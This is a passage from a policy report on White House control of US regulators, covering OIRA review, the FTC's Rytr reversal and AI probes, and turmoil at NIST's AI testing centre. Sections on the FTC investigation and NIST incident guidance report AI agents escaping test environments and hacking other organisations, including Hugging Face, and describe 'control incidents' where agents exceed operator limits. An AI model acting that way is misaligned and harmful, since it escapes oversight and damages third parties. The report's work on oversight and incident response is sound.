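5. OIRA reviews the proposed rule for up to 120 days and circulates it to other agencies and White House offices. They check the draft against the law and the President's priorities. Toy makers and AI companies may also request a meeting to make their case. The White House can delay the rule here, press for easier tests or return the draft.

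6. The commissioners vote on the version that OIRA has reviewed. Clark recommends adopting all the changes in one concluding vote. If the commissioners make a substantive change of their own, they have to send the draft back.

7. The commission publishes the proposal and takes comments from the public, in most cases for at least 60 days. This is the stage at which the White House has the least control, because anyone can now read the draft and object to it on the record.

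8. The commission revises the rule and sends the final version to OIRA. The White House gets a second chance to delay, change or return it, normally with another 90 days, or 45 if OIRA has already seen the same information and nothing material has changed.

The two reviews can last a total of 240 days if OIRA extends each one once. Clinton's order lets an agency publish if time runs out before OIRA has returned the draft, but Clark tells commissions to publish only after OIRA has concluded its review. The order also sets no limit on extensions requested by an agency's head, so a chair who sides with the White House could keep extending the review. Parents' groups could not sue to enforce the timetable, because the order creates no legally enforceable rights.

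The White House cannot issue the toy rule itself. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* points out that the Slaughter ruling left each agency's statutory powers unchanged, so the commission still has to vote. A clear statutory duty would protect the rule better, since the executive orders apply only as far as the law permits. If Congress required the toy rule by a fixed date, OIRA could not lawfully delay it past that date.

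Repealing the rule later could be much quicker. An OMB memo of October 2025 cut OIRA's review to 14 days for repeals and 28 days for other deregulatory changes, according to IHMM, a professional body for managers of hazardous materials. Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) predicts that the change will limit outside input. The commission would still have to follow the usual law on repeals, but the White House would delay its draft repeal far less than it delayed the original safety rule.

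### The case for direction

Kagan (2001) makes the best-known defence of presidential direction in *Presidential Administration*, written after working in the Clinton White House and before becoming a judge. She argues that presidential control makes agencies more accountable and more effective. Clinton, facing a hostile Congress, gave agencies written directives on subjects such as tobacco and guns, then announced the results as his own. Voters could therefore connect an agency's decision with the president they had elected, and officials who might have put off a difficult problem had a reason to act.

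Kagan's account also answers an older complaint that White House review exists to weaken regulation. She quotes Alan Morrison, who wrote in 1986 that Reagan's reviewers put cutting industry's costs "above all other considerations". Clinton used similar procedures to obtain more regulation. A President who wanted strict AI testing could do the same, and Clark's guidance provides for "prompt letters", in which OIRA suggests that an agency take up a problem. Presidential direction doesn't inherently favour more or less regulation, though the current ten-for-one requirement and the faster track for repeals plainly favour fewer rules.

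A more practical argument is that agencies need to coordinate. Several commissions regulate some use of AI, and a company could face incompatible definitions or testing duties if each worked alone. Review gives agencies a chance to find such conflicts before the rules bind anyone. The binding legal opinions are similarly meant to keep a company from getting one reading of a statute from the FTC and another from the Justice Department. Another argument for review is that it checks the cost of rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump executive order puts independent agencies on a leash* welcomes Executive Order 14215 because commissions had issued costly rules without the scrutiny that executive agencies faced, though it adds that even this scrutiny "isn't much".

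Kagan's legal argument does not go as far as the 2025 order. When a statute gives a power to the head of an executive agency, she reads it as usually letting the President direct how that power is used. But she excludes the heads of independent agencies and accepts that Congress may insulate officials from the President. Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, argues that even this narrower reading let Kagan bypass constitutional objections to a President "usurping power". Kagan was disputing the conventional view that the President may oversee and persuade, but that the decision belongs to the official Congress named. That distinction matters less in practice for commissioners now that they can lose their jobs for refusing to follow the President's directions.

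### The case against it

Critics fear that political staff will override people who understand the subject. Legal Planet's *Pushing Back Against Presidential Power* (2017) accepts that Presidents will always influence regulation, but argues that agencies, and especially their professional staff, need to be able to push back. Defenders can reply that OIRA has its own economists and scientists, and that experts have no special authority over how much safety is worth paying for. That reply works for questions of value but is weaker on technical ones, such as whether a test reliably detects a toy's dangerous answers, because the commission's engineers will usually know more than a White House reviewer. Applying the review to commissions may also cause practical difficulties. Sharon Block, a Harvard law professor of practice, told Communications Daily (*Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process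 Seems Unclear and Cumbersome*, 2025) that neither Congress nor the drafters of Clinton's order had anticipated it.

Another worry is favouritism. A company that fails to persuade a commission can try again at the White House, where its political connections may count for more. As a partial safeguard, OIRA must invite the agency to meetings with outsiders, publish who attended and pass on written comments. Executive Order 14215 contains no similar disclosure rule for a chair's regular consultations with White House policy councils. General rules leave less room for favouritism than individual cases do, since a testing requirement for AI toys, for example, applies to every toy maker. Kagan's defence deals mainly with rules, and Pierce (2026) notes that it gives only a few paragraphs to agency adjudication, the deciding of individual cases. It is therefore a poor guide to whether the White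 House should influence an investigation of one AI company.

The objection about hidden influence is harder to answer, because Kagan's case for accountability depends on voters being able to see what the President has done. Clinton's order requires agencies to identify the changes OIRA suggested and requires OIRA, after the rule is issued, to release all the documents it exchanged with the agency. Clark's guidance provides for less disclosure. It treats most of those documents as confidential, but the agency's original draft and the correspondence between senior officials will be released on request. The guidance also tells commissions not to reveal a draft before the review ends unless a statute requires it, and commissioners not to describe its contents in public statements. It tells officials not to share the materials with Congress.

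Some confidentiality is reasonable, since officials may not criticise a draft frankly if every remark will become public. But the government also failed to publish the Unified Agenda, its regular list of planned rules, in fall 2025 and spring 2026, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*. Voters can judge the President on a public command such as Executive Order 14365, but they cannot easily do so when White House staff persuade a commission to drop a safety test from a draft the public has never seen, or to abandon the rule before it reaches the list.

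## How has presidential direction changed the FTC's enforcement on AI?

White House direction has changed which conduct the FTC objects to, but it has not ended enforcement. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled a year-old settlement with Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, after the White House told it to review its past orders. In July 2026, again on presidential instructions, it proposed a broad theory of deception that could discourage AI companies from following some state laws. That summer, it also began investigating the leading AI developers over safety incidents.

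Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who voted against the Rytr settlement in 2024, has chaired the agency throughout. He was still chairman in mid-October 2026, when *Trump FTC Disappoints with Khan-tinued Biz Reg* (Palomarez, 2026) criticised his proposed rules on personalised pricing. He is also one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

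### The complaint against Rytr

Rytr's service drafts emails, song lyrics, job descriptions and other short texts. According to Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, subscribers chose a type of text, filled in a short form and received a draft. They could get unlimited output for $29 a month. One option, "Testimonial & Review", wrote product reviews from a product title or a few keywords.

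The FTC filed its complaint against Rytr in September 2024, when Democrats held the majority. It was one of five cases in a sweep called Operation AI Comply, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The FTC alleged that Rytr's tool invented specific details the user had never supplied, so a customer who posted the draft would almost certainly be posting something false. It also cited the volume of drafts. According to a dissent by Ferguson's Republican colleague Melissa Holyoak (Federal Register, 2024), 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews, and 114 had each generated more than 1,000. However, the FTC did not identify any draft that anyone had published.

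The complaint made two charges. The first used a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company that gives others the means to deceive the public is liable for deception. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that put false wool labels on its goods. The retailers knew the labels were false, but the shoppers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible. The second charge was that the review tool was unfair because it was likely to injure consumers and had little or no legitimate use.

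Rytr agreed to a consent order that was to last 20 years. The order banned it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or advertised for that purpose, and required it to keep records and report on its compliance. Rytr had already withdrawn the tool. Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer advocacy group, urged the FTC to approve the settlement, arguing that the tool would likely produce fraudulent reviews that would "poison the marketplace of information for consumers". The FTC's three Democratic commissioners made the order final on December 16, 2024, over the two Republicans' dissents.

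Ferguson's dissent argued that the FTC had stretched the doctrine. Rytr had made no false statement itself, and its tool wasn't inherently deceptive, since an honest customer could use it for a first draft and correct the mistakes. When a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, he wrote, the FTC must show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to deceive. He cited a case in which a court held a clockmaker liable because it knew that a firm licensing its trademark was using the name for fraud and did nothing. Without a knowledge requirement, Ferguson argued, the FTC could condemn the makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers, smartphones" and much else.

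He added that it was too early to regulate AI and that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write raised free-speech problems. But he said he might have supported the complaint if the tool really had no legitimate use.

The knowledge requirement matters beyond fake reviews because nearly every frontier model has both useful and harmful applications. On Ferguson's reading, the FTC could not use this doctrine against a developer merely because a criminal might misuse its model, but it could act if the developer knew that a particular customer was using the model to commit fraud. The difficult cases are those where a developer sees suspicious patterns but has no proof. Rytr may have been one of them, because 10,000 reviews from one account would give many suppliers a reason to ask questions. However, the FTC never alleged that Rytr knew what its customers did with the drafts.

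### The review of past orders

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which President Trump had called for in an executive order that January. Under the plan, the FTC was to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, "modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation". According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency was also to review investigations begun under the previous administration.

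By December the FTC had two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, because Trump had dismissed the Democrats in March and Holyoak had since left. On December 22 they voted 2–0 to cancel the Rytr settlement and explained why in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*.

**The commissioners found the complaint legally insufficient.** They largely repeated Ferguson's dissent on the means and instrumentalities claim. On the unfairness claim, they found that the complaint alleged no facts showing that the tool had injured consumers or was likely to. They also faulted the earlier majority for dismissing the tool's benefits without evidence. They wrote that they "cannot conceive of any need to continue an order" that is not based on a violation.

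The commissioners wrote that the settlement "unduly burdens innovation in the nascent AI industry" and therefore conflicts with the January executive order and the Action Plan. They quoted Ferguson's 2024 warning that the case risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

The legal ground alone would probably have been enough to end the order. The commissioners relied only on the public interest to reopen it, and the courts give them broad discretion over that. Their test weighs the need to change an order against the need to keep it. If Rytr had broken no law, the settlement protected nobody, and even a modest burden on the company would justify ending it. The order required two decades of record-keeping, which would burden any business, whether or not it used AI.

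The innovation ground would have been much weaker without the legal one, because the commissioners reasoned that the burden was undue since there had been no violation. They did not estimate how much the settlement burdened Rytr or the industry, and the ban covered only one of the company's 43 writing options. Their decision therefore leaves open whether the FTC would cancel a legally sound order because it slowed an AI company down. That question matters more for safety, since an order requiring a developer to test its models or restrict their use would almost always impose some burden.

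The White House's instruction probably explains the timing of the decision better than its result. Ferguson had reached the same legal conclusion ten months before the Action Plan, so nobody had to persuade him. Republicans had controlled the commission since March 2025, but it reopened the case only as part of the review that the plan required. The commissioners also faulted the settlement for contravening an executive order that Trump signed more than a month after the settlement became final, and that reasoning is hard to explain without presidential direction.

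This happened six months before the Slaughter ruling, while the 1935 precedent still formally protected commissioners. *Same as the Old Boss*, an analysis by the law firm Weil, also finds that the White House had significant influence over FTC enforcement before the Court ruled. It suggests that removal protection may mainly have given the party out of power a voice in the agency's decisions. The Rytr case supports that view. Two dissenters published detailed objections to the settlement in 2024, but no Democrat remained on the commission to defend it in 2025.

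### Correcting an overreach or breaking a settlement?

Supporters of the cancellation think the FTC should never have brought the case. In the FTC's announcement, Christopher Mufarrige, the head of its consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Holyoak made a related argument in 2024, warning that the agency can use settlements to advance weak legal theories that a court would probably reject, and that other companies then change their behaviour for fear of being next. On this view, leaving the order in place would have discouraged honest developers even though it directly restricted only Rytr.

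This argument is persuasive because the complaint did not identify any published review. But no court has tested either side's view of the law. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), from a technology think tank, found that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases involving AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits. The cancellation did not test the law either, because nobody in the proceeding had a reason to defend the order. The FTC would normally have had to tell Rytr what it proposed to change and allow 30 days for an answer, but Rytr consented and waived that right.

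The case against the cancellation is that it makes settlements less dependable. The Rytr order was supposed to last until 2044 but survived for just over a year. The main changes in that time were in the commission's membership and the President's policy. The commissioners did not claim that new facts had emerged or that Congress or a court had changed the law. A company that expects a friendlier commission after the next election therefore has reason to settle cheaply and wait. A competitor that gave up a similar product to stay within the law is not compensated.

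The law firms Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, and Parker Poe, in *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), both described the FTC's decision to set aside the Rytr order as unusual. JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability* points out that the decision gives other marketers an argument against similar charges. A later commission that wanted to revive this theory of liability would therefore have to overcome the FTC's own reasoning.

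Both views can be right, because an order can be legally weak and cancelling it can still unsettle other companies' expectations. The FTC could have limited the damage by citing only the legal defect, which would have threatened only orders with a similar defect. It also cited the President's innovation policy, which gave companies under other AI orders a reason to ask for the same treatment. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* identified the decision as the first FTC action to implement the Action Plan, whose instruction covers every final order the agency has issued.

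### A broader theory for state AI laws

By contrast, the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns AI companies against steering their systems' outputs in ways that customers would not reasonably expect. The FTC thinks this may be deceptive even if the company is trying to comply with a state law, and gives Colorado's recently revised AI Act as an example. A company may be able to avoid liability by telling customers truthfully what it designed the model to do. Trump demanded the statement on state AI laws in December 2025, and the FTC took comments on the proposed version until July 31, 2026.

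According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the FTC assumes that people reasonably expect an AI system to aim for truthful and accurate answers, and that they are likely to be misled if the developer secretly gives it another aim, such as promoting an ideology. For example, a state might require a hiring tool to produce similar scores for men and women. Under the proposed policy, a developer that adjusted its model to comply without disclosing the change might be deceiving employers who expected the most accurate prediction.

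Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the proposal as a significant extension of the FTC's authority. Deception cases have traditionally concerned what a company says about its product, but the proposal also covers how the company designs and optimises its model. Steptoe also reads the statement as advancing a theory of conflict pre-emption, under which federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

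The pre-emption theory is weak. Branch (2026) notes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC acknowledges its founding statute has no express pre-emption clause. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, told the agency it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both state and federal law. The disclosure option supports that objection, because a developer could adjust its model as the state requires and tell its customers so. Moriarty doubts that the statement contains a meaningful pre-emption argument, but calls its theory of deception fairly aggressive.

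Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EPIC (2026), which campaigns on privacy, argued that following a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no power to override the states. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, objected that the policy would make the FTC a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment. It also feared that such a vague standard would help officials pressure developers informally. A company unsure what the policy prohibited might change its model after a phone call from the government, without any formal case.

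The new proposal contrasts sharply with Ferguson's position in 2024, when he wrote that "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI" and that the FTC should not "bend the law to get at AI". He also objected to the Rytr complaint on free-speech grounds, much as EFF objects to the proposal. He could answer that Rytr's customers would have told any lies themselves, while the proposal concerns a developer that misleads its own customers. That legal difference is real, but the White House's priorities better explain why an agency so cautious about a review-writing tool should now examine how developers train their models. Branch finds that the statement closely tracks the administration's AI agenda, including its July 2025 order on "woke AI".

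The FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness and 1983 statement on deception summarised principles from decided cases. TechFreedom doubts that the agency can support its non-binding statement on AI in the same way, because its AI cases provide no comparable body of decisions. A developer may still comply with the statement to avoid an expensive investigation.

### What the FTC still enforces

The FTC has said that it will continue to pursue companies that lie about what their AI can do. In its Rytr decision, it gave the example of DoNotPay, which it had accused of deceiving customers about the capabilities of its AI service. Ferguson had supported that case in 2024. The settlement became final on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump took office, so it shows that the political parties agree on false advertising but is little evidence of how actively the new leadership enforces the law.

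The FTC still acts against fake reviews, but it now concentrates on the businesses that use them. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes this as a move from the tool to the conduct, and notes that the agency has sent companies letters about its rule on fake reviews. Congress also gave the FTC the job of enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. In May 2026 Ferguson reminded technology companies that they had to comply by May 19.

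The Republican commission has remained concerned about children's use of chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). The FTC asked how they reduce harm to children, what they tell parents, how they enforce age limits and what they do with personal information from conversations. The commissioners approved this general study 3–0.

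The FTC's investigation of frontier developers could have much larger consequences. The agency opened it in summer 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* describes the investigation as the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents.

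On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's source, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also planned to compel senior executives to answer questions and to send demands to outside AI organisations. An FTC official had earlier named METR, a research group that both companies had used to investigate their incidents.

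Ferguson's public comments fit his position in the Rytr case. He said that the people operating a "rogue" AI are responsible for it, not the tool (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). He has also suggested that developers should be liable if they tell agents to run a security test and the agents hack someone. Rytr's customers would have decided whether to post a fake review, whereas the AI developers were running these agents themselves. A company could therefore be liable for its own conduct without the theory that Ferguson rejected in 2024.

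It is less clear how far the White House wants the FTC to go. Trump has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, but he has said that the government can use existing laws against AI companies that cause harm. Ferguson likewise wants to apply existing law before Congress passes anything new. *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe* (Gold, 2026) reported doubts about how thorough the investigation would be, given the administration's light approach to regulation.

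The FTC would also have to connect the incidents to consumers, because an attack on another company's computers does not automatically cause the consumer injury that an unfairness case requires. A deception case might be easier to prove. If a developer advertised strong safeguards while its internal records showed they were failing, the FTC could bring a conventional false-advertising case without deciding how safe a frontier model must be.

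## What has happened to the government's AI testing and standards staff?

To prove that a developer's safeguards are weaker than advertised, the government needs people who can test them. Many of those people work at the Center, the small testing body inside NIST. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, reports that the Center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

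Since early 2025 the Center has lost three directors, changed its name twice and come under closer White House supervision. In June 2026 officials told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. It has continued to test models and write guidance, so the harm to its leadership and public record is clearer than any harm to its technical work.

### From safety institute to standards center

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release and published the results. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, weeks after President Trump took office. The institute did not take part in that month's international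 AI summit in Paris. It narrowly escaped large cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*.

As that title suggests, officials first planned a new name that kept the word "safety". An early draft of the announcement also gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. By the time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June 2025, the name had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

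On September 29, 2026, the President instructed agencies to say "super intelligence", and by mid-October the Center had been renamed a second time, to its present name.

The table sets the safety institute's published goals from 2024 beside the mission statement on NIST's current page for the Center.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | The Center, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science, practice and adoption of AI safety | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
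| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Standards | Develop and spread safety practices | Write guidelines on security and help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Foreign systems | No separate goal | Assess rivals' systems, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
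| Work abroad | Build international cooperation on AI safety | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and secure US dominance of standards |

Nearly all of this change dates from June 2025. In *NIST Announcements*, a set of slides for NIST's outside advisers, Burkhardt (2025) already described the Center as industry's "primary point of contact". The current page repeats that sentence with "SI" in place of "AI", and its six tasks correspond to the six Lutnick assigned in 2025. The second renaming therefore did not change the Center's job.

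The first renaming made a bigger difference. A chatbot that encourages self-harm, or a hiring tool that discriminates, fell within the 2024 goals but is hard to describe as a national security risk. But the Center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities. These parts of the old mission matter most for frontier models, so Carson's description was fair for those models.

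### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the Center, but he was gone within days. Mitchell reports that the department said it "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the hiring process. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job.

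MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. The department has not confirmed this account, but the timing fits, and the department's public statement gives no other reason for his removal.

It is reasonable to worry about an official testing the products of a company he has just left. Ethics rules normally address this by requiring him to step aside from certain decisions or sell his shares, whichever company he worked for. Barring people because they worked for one particular company would be a different policy. If the reports about Burns are right, the White House treated experience at Anthropic as disqualifying. Yet the Center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work on making models behave as intended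 at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Barring former Anthropic employees would also shrink an already small pool of candidates, since much of the experience in testing frontier models is at the companies that build them.

Chris Fall took the post instead. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent three years as a vice-president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Axios reported on July 20 that he was leaving after three months (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026).

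A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. But the department's April announcement, as Mitchell quotes it, had called him "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall, and asked in a letter to Lutnick for the justification in each case (Khanna, 2026). The public evidence for a forced exit is much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

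Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director of the Center three weeks after taking over NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November, more than three months later. Raman's dual role keeps the Center's formal chain of command intact, but it also means that the person responsible for testing frontier models has to run all of NIST.

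### The White House as supervisor

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials into the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the Center. Burns lost the job around that time.

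The Associated Press added to this account on November 8, in a story that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the Center, and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

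The Center never had legal independence, although the story calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The President could already ask for its findings and tell it what to study. The new arrangement changes how visible that control is. A written order from Lutnick would leave a document that Congress could request and reporters could quote, whereas an informal reporting line may leave little record of who asked for a test or decided to withhold its results.

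Critics in the Associated Press story fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The story does not identify any finding that officials have altered, though the informality of the arrangement would make an actual case harder to detect.

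Others argue that closeness to the President could bring the Center prominence and perhaps more money. It had little influence from further away. Transformer found that it was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted two Anthropic models and delayed an OpenAI one. Staff appear to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the government took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but the Center's results seem to have had little effect on the decision, which White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders fought over. The aides might at least listen to testers who worked near them.

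Britain provides some support for this view. Its AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. Being close to a head of government evidently doesn't prevent good technical work. But the British institute also has far more staff and money, which may explain its influence as much as Leung's role as adviser does.

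The Center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the Center's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. By its count, the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

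Most of the promised money would have to come from Congress, where several efforts to raise the budget began without the new reporting line. In April 2026 a group of House members asked their colleagues to increase funding for NIST and the Center, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). A bill in the House Science Committee would give the Center $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed, and a broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. White House support could help such bills pass. But no public account of the reporting change mentions a request for more money, so the argument that the change would bring influence is much stronger than the argument that it would bring funding.

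### What the Center still publishes

In June 2026 administration officials, including Cairncross, directed the Center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out that month's order on early access to frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported this, relying on the Wall Street Journal. The Center was to continue its evaluations internally and share them within government. The directive came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

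Members of both parties objected. On June 26, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios that published findings help researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd (2026) supported the administration's security aims and the NSA's larger role, and asked only that the administration allow publication "to the extent possible".

By November the Associated Press was reporting that the Center had "stopped publishing its research". That description is too broad. Since the June directive, the Center and the rest of NIST have issued at least the following:

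- July 17: an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) found that its overall abilities matched those of an American model released six months earlier, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.
- July 23: a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published one week after the model's release.
- July 27: a NIST platform for grading AI models on data that it does not otherwise release, as Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported.
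- August: a draft four-stage method that helps organisations design their own AI tests. Comments closed on October 6, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).
- October: ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions.
- November 2: findings from a May workshop on AI incidents that drew more than 400 people, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).
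- November 24: the draft guidance on measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Most of these items concern methods. The two assessments of named products are both of Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. The directive therefore seems to have stopped public reviews of American frontier models, while reviews of Chinese competitors and general guidance continued.

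Security concerns may justify some of this difference. American developers give the Center confidential access to models before release, and a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, so publishing a review of one reveals less. But officials announced that the safeguards on two Chinese models did not stop the models from helping with attacks, and a similarly brief finding about an American model would not have to reveal how to defeat its safeguards. Customers comparing products now get official warnings about only Chinese models.

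The Center's assessments of Chinese models have also narrowed. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan told the Center to study Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained in August that the Center had reportedly stopped publishing such findings. The summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment covers abilities and safeguards but not propaganda, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber abilities.

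The October guidance is the most relevant to safety enforcement. The Center at NIST wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. It doesn't count if an agent follows a hacker's hidden instructions, because someone instructed it. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one.

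The guidance recommends that developers give agents only the access they need, test their controls before relying on them, and build ways to shut an agent down quickly. Developers should also expect that agents will often find and exploit weak points in security. After an incident, developers should preserve evidence, strengthen containment before restarting, notify the government and share information publicly. This advice goes well beyond the three examples of risk in the Center's mission statement, so the Center's staff have evidently kept some freedom to work on the problems developers face. But officials are now restricting public disclosure by the Center while recommending it to companies.

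### NIST beyond the Center

The Center depends on its parent agency, NIST, which has also been through upheaval. Early in 2025 NIST prepared to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees, though the immediate cuts were much smaller. Slides from that June by Burkhardt, then the acting director, list changes in seven senior posts. Acting officials filled six, including the heads of finance, legal affairs and standards coordination. Raman did not take over as director until June 30, 2026. Acting officials can keep an agency running, but they are badly placed to make commitments that take years, such as hiring a specialist team or building a new testing programme.

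The administration also proposed cutting NIST's overall budget in 2025, according to Axios. MacKenzie notes that the same plan would have maintained funding for AI research. AI staff therefore had more protection than many of their colleagues, although they still rely on NIST's laboratories, lawyers and hiring office.

Under the AI Action Plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Supporters consider those references political and think they don't belong in technical guidance. Critics can answer that false output and unequal error rates are measurable product faults, even if an administration objects to those terms.

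Removing the references would not affect a test of whether a model can write a cyberattack. It would matter more for ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring and lending. Where a law or contract adopts the framework, an edit made on White House instructions can change what a company has to do.

Federal agencies also get technical advice from committees of outsiders, which cost little and are easy to dissolve. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the AI Safety and Security Board. The board had brought together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, civil-rights leaders and academics. A President cannot abolish the National AI Advisory Committee by order because Congress created it by statute in 2020, but the Commerce Secretary chooses its members and nobody has to take its advice.

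Companies and academics can still contribute outside advice. NIST runs a consortium with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI, according to its list of recent announcements, and the President's science council is preparing the report on AI risks. But a council that the President appoints to answer his questions is less likely to raise unwelcome ones than a committee with a standing duty under statute.

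### Schedule Policy/Career

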